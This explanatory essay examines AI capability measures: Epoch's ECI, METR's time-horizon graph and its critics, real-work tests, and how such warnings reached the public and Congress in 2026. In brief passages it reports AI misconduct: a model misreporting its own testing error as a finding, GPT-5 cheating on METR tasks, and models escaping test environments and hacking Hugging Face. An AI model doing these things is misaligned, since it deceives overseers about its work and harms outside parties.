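A computer sets these numbers by looking for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method works because the benchmarks have some models in common. If some models were tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is. This puts a model tested only on the old benchmark on the same scale as one tested only on the new benchmark.

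Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a test of machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. The first two rows below are Epoch AI's figures, and the last two follow from the formula. The highest ECI in late October was 169, shared by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

| ECI | Expected score on ARC-AGI | Expected score on WeirdML |
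|---|---|---|
| 140 | 25% | 39% |
| 150 | 72% | 59% |
| 169 | 99.3% | 87% |
| 179 | 99.9% | 94% |

An increase in ECI from 140 to 150 raises the ARC-AGI score by 47 percentage points, but an increase from 169 to 179 raises it by less than one. On a graph of ARC-AGI scores, progress would seem to have stopped, while on a graph of the ECI the two gains are the same height.

The formula also gives a model's ability from its score. A model that scores 72% on ARC-AGI must have an ability of about 145.4 + ln(0.72/0.28)/0.21, or 150, so it should score about 59% on WeirdML. If it scores far less, either it is unusually good at ARC-AGI puzzles or one number isn't enough to describe its ability.

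A single score often doesn't fully describe a model's abilities. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. By late October, Epoch AI listed Astra's overall score as 169. A score can change even when the model doesn't, because Epoch AI refits the scale as new results come in. The only fixed points are Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

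Those anchors are arbitrary, and so is the size of a point. Epoch AI intends a ten-point rise to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and when it launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that the spacing comes from the modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. This is a fair objection to reading much into the shape of the line, but it matters less for the claim that one model is ahead of another.

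Someone watching for danger would most want to detect a sudden change of slope. Ho and colleagues found that progress in their data almost doubled in speed around April 2024. But when they ran the same detection method on simulated histories with no acceleration, it found one 38% of the time. They recommend treating such a signal as a reason to look more closely.

The ECI has no maximum, but it still needs tests that today's models partly fail. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, so if nobody wrote harder benchmarks, new models would soon stop qualifying. The index also lacks a line showing human performance, which was the one feature of the older graphs that needed no explanation. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries to add one but runs into the problem that some tasks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single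 order of difficulty fits both.

### Scores and ordinary work

Unlike most jobs, a benchmark question comes with everything needed to answer it and, usually, a mark scheme. In 2026 Epoch AI tested how much this matters by giving AI models some of its own staff's work. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

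The graders checked each task against a list of requirements, using the standards they apply to colleagues. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task, but a manager would send back work that scored 65%, so the score doesn't mean that the models could do 65% of the job.

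The mistakes were often errors of judgment. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's house style to follow, but it designed a graphic too cluttered to read easily. Both models did better at coding and data analysis, where the task was clearly defined.

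A month later, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Again, none of the six, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard for employees. There were only a handful of tasks, and staff at one small organisation both wrote them and marked the answers, so the exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight. The errors are more informative, because an exam with an answer key would rarely expose errors of this kind.

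Larger tests of paid work exist, but they have similar limits. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects, and people judge whether the results are at least as good as a professional's. When the test came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that newer models do substantially better. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed this test and two others like it. They expect scores to rise with real usefulness, but the projects are self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't show that an agent could do a whole job.

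Epoch AI's test has also begun to run out. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If Hong and colleagues keep removing tasks that models master, the average could stay near 65% for years while models take over more of the work.

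## How is the graph of task lengths made, and how far can it be trusted?

METR's graph avoids the ceiling that flattens benchmark curves, because its vertical axis measures working time, which has no maximum. People who have never seen a benchmark can also understand the unit, since most of them know what two hours of skilled work is like. But the graph assumes that METR knows how long each task takes people, and that this time is a decent guide to how hard an AI will find the task. Critics have challenged both assumptions, and so far they have cast more doubt on the individual measurements than on the rising trend.

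### From tasks to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a software developer one to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Ninety-seven are longer software problems from a suite called HCAST, which take between a minute and 30 hours. The other seven are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, another suite, that METR rates at eight hours each.

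In one nine-minute task, the agent has to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, it has to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a script that does so. In one eight-hour task, it has to achieve a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies. A computer can mark every answer, so the test is practical to repeat for each new model, but it excludes work that only a person could judge.

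METR then hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. It generally gave them the same instructions and tools as the agents. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours, while an ordinary average would be two and a half. The calculation leaves out failures, which made up nearly half of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks. For 21 tasks, METR had no human times and used its researchers' estimates.

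An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. Each agent attempts each task about eight times, or six in METR's current procedure. METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, using human performance as the pass mark for tasks with graded scores. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent cheated, then re-score them. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions many cases of cheating by GPT-5.

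METR then fits a curve to each agent's passes and fails:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is 50%. METR uses the *h* and β that best match the agent's results. It groups close variants of a task into families and gives each task less weight the larger its family is, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

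Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

### The formula at work on GPT-5

GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes is its reading at 50% success. At 80%, METR's reading was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. These two numbers are enough to recover the whole curve. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so

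β × (ln 137 − ln 25) = ln 4

which gives β ≈ 0.815. A 16-hour task is 960 minutes long, so the exponent is 0.815 × (ln 960 − ln 137), or about 1.59, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^1.59), or 17%. Other lengths work the same way.

| Task length for a human expert | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
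| 16 hours | 17% |

GPT-5 fails some tasks far shorter than its 50% time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes and completes some far longer ones, so the horizon is not a sharp cutoff. A manager who needs reliable work would care more about its 80% horizon of 25 minutes.

METR found that GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always fails at another third, and gives mixed results on the rest. Its chance of success is therefore not 50% on every two-hour task. If it were, three independent tries would succeed at least once 87.5% of the time, but repeated tries have not helped with the tasks that GPT-5 always fails.

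The formula would also give a horizon for 99% success, about 29 seconds for GPT-5, but METR doesn't publish one. Thomas Kwa, the original paper's lead author, explains in a January 2026 note for METR that measuring it would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could pass more than 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

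### Seven months, then less than four

In the original paper, horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. They doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope more than any single point. If METR picks easy tasks, every model's horizon rises together and the slope barely changes. By extending the line, Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

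The paper noted that progress might have sped up in 2024. By August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. These figures are based on only a few models.

Agents were also running out of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. METR therefore released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in early 2026, adding longer tasks and removing some flawed ones. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the new suite has 228 tasks, with 157 from HCAST, five from RE-Bench and the same 66 very short ones. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* treats the new results as confirming the faster trend since 2024. It predicts that growth will slow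 again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful answers, makes up a sizable share of companies' spending on compute.

The larger suite also soon became too limited to measure new models precisely. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was three and a half hours or six and a half. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) did not take the 12 hours literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and METR had often guessed how long people would need for them.

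She did take the jump seriously. In January she had forecast a best horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours. By March that forecast felt much too cautious to her.

On 3 March METR fixed a mistake that had affected its measurements. The mistake was in regularisation, a part of the fitting procedure that limits extreme values. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and published its warning about readings above 16 hours. Few tasks were that long, so one or two lucky passes could move a model's horizon by many hours.

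In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks much longer than those in the old suite. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. This is about tenfold growth a year, and the expected slowdown has not happened.

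| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4× |
| ryan_greenblatt, 2024 | 185 days | 3.9× |
| ryan_greenblatt, 2025 to August | 135 days | 6.5× |
| METR's November 2026 update, as Faisal reports it | 3.6 months | 10× |

If this pace continues, the best models will reach a horizon of one working month (at 40 hours a week) in spring 2027, more than a year before the earliest date in the original paper's range. The week-long measurement is less reliable than the early ones because METR timed people on most of the short tasks but estimated how long people would need for the new ones.

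METR also tested models on work that a computer can't mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

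Models have still improved at these tasks. METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Presumably a design can meet a minimum standard without being one that anyone at METR would use. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. So there is no trend line for judgment like the one for task length. Epoch AI's staff also found the models' judgment lacking when they gave them tasks from their own jobs.

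### Three people per task

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph*, published in the newsletter *Transformer*, that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the benchmark, partly because its tasks are unrealistic. Agents don't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, one mistake rarely ruins the result, and little in the environment changes unless the agent changes it.

METR reports much the same in its paper. It scored its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", and no model passed more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the main result. But success rose at a similar pace on both halves, which suggests that messiness lowers the trend line without flattening it. This evidence is decent but limited, because a computer could mark even the messiest of these tasks.

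Witkin's objections to the human times are stronger. METR had 286 successful attempts at about 100 of the longer tasks, or roughly three per task, and recruited people mainly through its employees' professional contacts. The recruits earned $50 to $100 an hour, so slower work meant more pay. METR also offered bonuses for speed, but one of them went only to the fastest person on each task. METR reviewed 50 recordings and found that people on tasks of five to 15 minutes spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On a few issues from METR's own code, its engineers were five to 18 times as fast as the contractors.

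METR defines a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer, with little knowledge of the project, could do in two hours. An agent usually starts with little knowledge too, so this is a fair comparison, but it isn't a good measure of how much of an experienced employee's day the agent could replace.

The trend could be right even if the human times are wrong. If every human time is five times too long, every horizon is too, and the doubling time doesn't change. Witkin replies that the errors are probably uneven. A specialist might save little time on a two-minute task but a lot on an eight-hour one, in which case the long tasks are shorter than METR thinks and horizons have grown more slowly.

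To estimate the size of this effect, suppose METR is right about one-minute tasks, its eight-hour tasks really take a fifth as long, and the error grows smoothly in between. Going from one minute to eight hours takes 8.9 doublings, while going from one minute to 96 minutes takes 6.6, so a doubling time of seven months would become about nine. If METR's eight-hour estimates were 18 times too long, it would become about 13 months. Horizons would still nearly double every year in this extreme case, which applies the largest gap between METR's engineers and its contractors to tasks that METR wrote to need little background.

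*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) tested the human times more thoroughly. METR treats each task's length as exact, but this reanalysis allows for the small number of attempts, the failures and the tasks whose length METR guessed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because a person who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take more than six. Some of METR's choices therefore make tasks look too short, while paying people by the hour and giving them unfamiliar work makes tasks look too long.

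ErnestScribbler couldn't test one possible bias without more data from METR. If stronger people attempted the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and horizons would actually be growing faster than METR's line shows. This is the opposite of Witkin's worry, and both could be true.

Models may also have seen the answers, a third problem that better timing can't fix. Witkin notes that about a third of HCAST's tasks have public solutions. In *How to game the METR plot* (December 2025), the LessWrong user shash42 adds that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for leading models at the time, so passing one or two more would noticeably raise a model's horizon. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems, which AI companies train their models to do for commercial reasons. In a note for METR, Kwa accepts the general point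 that companies can train a model on any task a computer can mark, so it is hard to write such tasks without overestimating how well the model would do at real work.

### Is every tenfold rise equally impressive?

On METR's logarithmic scale, a rise from three minutes to 30 is as tall as a rise from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the first rise is much easier. The two statisticians, both at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They let the data decide the shape instead:

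log-odds of success = α − β × f(log *t*)

Here α is the model's ability, and *f* converts human time into difficulty for an AI. METR's version is the special case where *f* is a straight line. The fitted curve is mostly close to straight, but it is almost flat between two and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI, although some take people up to 15 times as long as others. A model that can do the two-minute tasks can therefore nearly do the 30-minute ones, and a small gain in ability moves its horizon from two minutes to 30. GPT-4's horizon, at about four minutes, is within this range.

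The new curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight line did, on all 12 measures. It changed the estimates most for models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and moved some horizons outside METR's error bars.

None of this refutes the trend. The calculation doesn't use release dates, and Nguyen and Fithian say explicitly that they don't challenge the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's ability α instead of its horizon and rescaled it to fit METR's axis, the points landed almost exactly on METR's own. So METR's graph seems to be a good record of rising ability, though its labels in minutes are somewhat wrong in the middle. Kwa had already written that a more flexible curve would be better. METR kept the simple one because it was easier to understand, there were too few tasks to fit much more, and the error bars already took around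 300,000 separate fits.

The finding is more troubling for forecasts, because nobody knows the shape of *f* beyond the longest tasks METR has tested. If week-long and month-long tasks are about equally hard for AI, horizons could jump from a week to a month after a modest improvement in ability. If difficulty instead rises steeply with task length, horizons could stall even as ability keeps rising. A straight line fitted to past results can't show which will happen.

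### From test tasks to real work

Even a perfect horizon would apply only to one kind of work. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the lengths of the horizons differ greatly. Horizons in mathematics are close to those in software, while those for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Sometimes task length is hardly related to success. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, which ought to reflect the hours involved, did not predict whether its models could do it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. The method ranked models well, but the paper treats the horizons as summaries of that one benchmark, not as constants that describe a model everywhere.

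METR's best-known test of AI on real work is a trial with experienced open-source developers in early 2025. The developers supplied 246 issues from projects they already worked on, and they expected each issue to take two hours or less. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers predicted AI would save them time, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then had a horizon of about an hour, so a reader of the graph might well have expected it to help.

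The result did not last. In February 2026 METR reported that returning developers were now about 20% faster with AI, though the estimate was uncertain. Some developers had started to hold back work they didn't want to do without AI, which probably hid part of the benefit. The trial includes the time people spend writing instructions, waiting, and checking or repairing what the agent produces, which the horizon leaves out. METR has also found that agents score much worse when people judge the whole result than when automated tests check it.

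In November 2026 two AI companies' own records provided a much larger comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures how well the company's coding agents perform tasks from its researchers. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs, but failed 75% of the time at complex code for running finished models.

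A 50% horizon of a few hours at most is far below METR's figure of a working week. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the horizons at 80% success, where the gap is even larger. He had no METR measurement for the newest models, so he estimated their horizons from their ECI scores. For the same models, these estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times the one he derived from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. For the best model available on 1 September, he estimated 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes).

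The ratio of 33 is fairer because it compares each model with itself, but it is still very large. Part of it probably reflects whose working time is used to measure the tasks. If OpenAI measures length by how long its own researchers would take, it records shorter lengths than it would using METR's contractors. METR's engineers were five to 18 times as fast as contractors on their own code, and a similar difference at OpenAI would explain much of the gap.

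Naam lists three responses from critics. One is that the ECI, which covers much more than software, might not be the best basis for the estimate. GPT-6 Astra's software engineering score was two points below its overall score, but at Epoch AI's original rate of about five points per doubling, that difference would inflate its predicted horizon by only about a third. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could affect the comparison with the best model available, but it can't explain a gap between OpenAI's models and their own predicted horizons. Naam complains, with some reason, that Anthropic has not published comparable data.

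The third response, that some real tasks are impossible, could matter a great deal. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its suite, but a researcher may ask an agent for something that can't be done, or can't be done with the information provided. If, say, 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to succeed at 80% overall. On GPT-5's curve, this alone would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to less than five. Together with the difference between insiders and contractors, it could produce a gap as large as Naam's even if METR's measurements were correct, though anyone handing a job to an agent would still face that gap.

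Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend predicts. This would be a more serious problem, because a widening gap suggests that gains on test tasks aren't carrying over to real work. But four months is a short time, and METR's trend implies only a little more than one doubling over that period. OpenAI also reports in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published in September, that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. If they hand over harder two-hour tasks as the agents improve, the success rate on two-hour tasks can stay flat while the agents get much better.

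## Did any of these graphs become a public icon?

METR's graph became famous despite its technical weaknesses, but mainly among people who work on AI, write about it or invest in it. The ozone hole, by contrast, was familiar even to people with no interest in chemistry.

Four kinds of evidence would show that a graph had reached the wider public. Newspapers and broadcasters would reproduce it and eventually stop explaining it. Politicians would hold it up in debates. Cartoonists would use it for jokes that only work if the audience knows the original. And survey respondents shown the graph without its title could say what it was about. The survey would be the best evidence, because the other three mostly reflect what journalists and politicians think the public knows.

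Polls about fear of AI can't show whether a graph became an icon, because people can fear AI without having seen one. In a YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News in October 2025, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The poll came four months before Sky News covered METR's graph and about six months before The New York Times profiled METR, so that coverage can't be what worried the majority.

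### Training compute and the data centre

Training compute has influenced the law more than the other two measures, through legal thresholds based on it. But legislators took a number from the vertical axis and didn't need the graph, and few Californians probably know that 10²⁶ appears in state law.

The public is much more aware of the data centres where AI is trained than of these graphs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64% said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. Gallup and Economist/YouGov polls each found that at least 71% opposed having a data centre nearby, a larger share than opposed a nuclear plant. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. The governors of Texas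 and Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict it over the summer.

Data centres therefore work fairly well as a warning signal, because people recognise them, connect them with harm to themselves and act. But the harm people have in mind is often a bigger electricity bill, not the loss of control that worries AI researchers.

Data centres are also easy to photograph. *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026), a feature in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, presents AI as a threat to rival climate change. Its picture shows homes near the building site of Meta's 1,000-acre data centre in El Paso, Texas.

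### Benchmarks

Benchmark graphs have appeared in prominent places, including *Science* and Our World in Data, but they change too often to become familiar. Satellite maps of the ozone hole looked much the same each year because the hole opened over Antarctica every spring. A newspaper that explained ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025 would have had to introduce a different test less than a year later. The graph with the "human" line had the best chance of becoming an icon because it combined many tests in one picture, but it went out of date within two years.

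AI companies use benchmarks in public warnings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* combines public benchmark results with the company's internal data to argue that AI is already speeding up AI development. It adds that AI capable of designing its own successor could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for. The benchmarks are supporting evidence, and a reader could accept or reject the warning without remembering any of them.

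### METR's graph and its audience

METR's graph has by far the strongest claim to being a public icon. The New York Times profiled METR in April 2026, and other papers reprinted the article. In The Star's reprint, *How do you measure an AI boom?*, the reporter writes that no other AI data has captured the public's attention in quite the same way. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, says that METR's measurements have "escaped containment" from Silicon Valley and reached broader audiences.

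The profile describes audiences that are still quite specialised. AI researchers, Wall Street investors and industry watchers study each update for signs that the boom is speeding up or fading. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the highest time horizon, and chief executives have changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments. The reporter considers it only a slight exaggeration to say that the graph is holding up the world's stock markets. According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, as talk of an AI bubble grew in late 2025, many people called the graph the most important chart in the economy and welcomed a steeper line, because the graph was their best evidence against a crash.

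The profile also compares the graph with two earlier ones, Moore's Law and the slides on internet growth that the stock analyst Mary Meeker presented during the dot-com years. People used both to decide where to invest. Neither was a warning, and most people outside technology and finance would struggle to draw either.

Other writers also suggest that the graph has a limited audience, sometimes unintentionally. Robert Wiblin, whose podcast is popular with people concerned about AI risk, calls it the "single most watched measure of AI progress", which describes its standing among people who watch such measures. Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, writes that it dominates discussion among those who believe AI is the most important technology of their lifetime. He tells readers they may have seen it once or several thousand times, then explains,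 for those who haven't seen it, what METR is and what the axes mean.

We can infer something about what readers already know from how much editors explain. *Der Spiegel* put the ozone hole on its cover in 1987 and could expect people to recognise it. In 2026 The New York Times called METR obscure and spent several paragraphs on how it makes the graph. MIT Technology Review called it the most misunderstood graph in AI in a headline, so its editors assumed that readers had come across it, but they were writing for a technology magazine's readers.

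The graph has also reached a general news audience. Sky News reported on it in February 2026, and at least one British local radio station, Coast FM, put the story on its website as *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026). According to the story, the whole tech world can seem to be "hanging on the latest update to one graph". Local radio listeners had a chance to hear about METR, but they may not have remembered it a week later, and the story treats the graph as something other people are obsessed with.

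METR's graph does pass the parody test, at least among insiders. Thompson uses a meme to show how heavily AI enthusiasts rely on METR's analysis, and he argues that a measure that becomes a meme "gains in popularity what it forfeits in precision". People overgeneralized the finding almost from the start. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus complained that social media posts applied it to tasks of every kind, although METR had tested software work and did not claim more.

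The graph's appeal may also depend on which results METR chose to promote. Witkin thinks the benchmark would have had much less impact if METR had led with the results on its messier tasks. He is probably right, because a line that climbs past one human working day after another makes a better story than one that stays near the bottom of the chart.

Some of METR's own staff found that the graph needed explaining in everyday terms. After the result for Claude Opus 4.6, one researcher wrote to old college friends that he now felt very confident the future would be "totally insane and chaotic", and posted the note on social media. His colleague Joel Becker told Sky News that he had stopped paying into a pension once he understood the trend. Both stories are easier to repeat in conversation than a doubling time, and they frighten people who have never seen the graph.

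### The trend inside essays and stories

Far more people have come across METR's trend as a sentence in someone else's argument than as a graph. The biggest example is the essay *Something Big Is Happening* by Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI. He published it on his blog on 9 February 2026, and Fortune ran it two days later. It has reportedly had more than 80 million views, according to Wikipedia. The essay also spread well beyond the technology press. The conservative commentator Matt Walsh shared it and the Washington Post columnist Megan McArdle wrote about it, according to VibeCodeHQ, a website about programming with AI.

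In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) cites METR for the claim that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, and perhaps every four. But he opens by asking readers to think back to February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and stockpiling toilet paper seemed eccentric. He also describes a new model whose decisions felt to him like judgment, even taste. The memory of the pandemic serves the same purpose as the ozone "shield" because it gives people a familiar experience of something small that suddenly becomes enormous. Two weeks later, Sky News used the same comparison to explain METR's graph.

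Shumer told CNBC that the essay's core message was that working people should start using AI and experimenting with it. Following this advice would have meant buying a chatbot subscription, which is a different kind of action from what the ozone warnings called for.

*AI 2027* used the trend in a much darker forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors published this scenario in April 2025, about two weeks after METR's original paper. It is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Their forecast drew heavily on METR's trend and allowed that each doubling might take less time than the one before.

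That possibility makes a large difference to the dates. Ten doublings take a time horizon from one hour to 1,024 hours, or about six working months. If every doubling takes four months, this takes 40 months. Suppose instead that the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The total is then

4 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰)/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 26 months

and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. An infinite horizon is a sign that the formula has stopped describing anything real, but a forecaster who takes the early part of such a curve seriously will expect dramatic events much sooner than one who extends a straight line. In 2025 METR had too few data points to show which was right.

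The scenario went viral, and Vice President JD Vance told The New York Times in a May 2025 interview that he had read it. If METR's trend influenced him, it did so as part of a story about what might happen in particular months, which is very different from a senator presenting the chart in public.

### The resignation that reached Congress

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards superintelligence that could improve itself. He added that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that two researchers still at Anthropic publicly supported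 parts of his account. One of them, the alignment science lead Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade above 10%.

The post spread much further than earlier resignations had.

| Text | Date | Reported views |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic | February 2026 | about 1 million |
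| Matt Shumer's essay | February 2026 | more than 80 million |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic | September 2026 | 140 million |

X can count the same person more than once in these figures, and they cover different lengths of time. The Sharma figure, for example, is for the first 48 hours. But the gap between Sharma and Coxon is too large for these differences in counting to explain. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge and is the source of the 140 million figure, says that relatives and friends with no technical background contacted him about Coxon's post. In February, by contrast, METR's researcher had to write to his friends to tell them that something was happening.

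The table also shows that a resignation doesn't always get more views than an argument. Sharma's resignation post and Shumer's essay came out in the same week, and the essay, which cited METR's trend, had about 80 times as many views.

Congress reacted within days. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI, and Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". According to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), the post got three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to back the same bill, which years of hearings had failed to do.

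Some of this would have happened anyway. Senator Bernie Sanders had announced his plan to ban the development of superintelligence a week before Coxon posted, so the post can't have caused it (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic researcher quits, says AI firms are ‘gambling with our lives’*).

The post changed what politicians were willing to say faster than it changed the law. The leaders who control the agenda did much less than the members calling for action. The House had only four days of business left before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson gave no sign of planning a broad AI law. The only related bill he scheduled dealt with data centres. A senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility.

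### Why this post, and was there a graph?

Coxon attributes the reach of his post to timing. In a Wired interview quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, he pointed to recent cases of AI models escaping from their test environments. In July, OpenAI's models broke out during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models soon afterwards. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, agrees that these incidents mattered, and adds OpenAI's mathematical breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. He thinks warnings had failed to spread for years because the public wasn't receptive, and that by September it was.

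Lichtenberg gives more weight to the data centres. Public opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, so Sharma resigned just as it was changing, while Coxon found an audience that already distrusted the industry. He also raises the possibility of what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein called an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and chance can decide which post starts one. With only a handful of resignations to compare, nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

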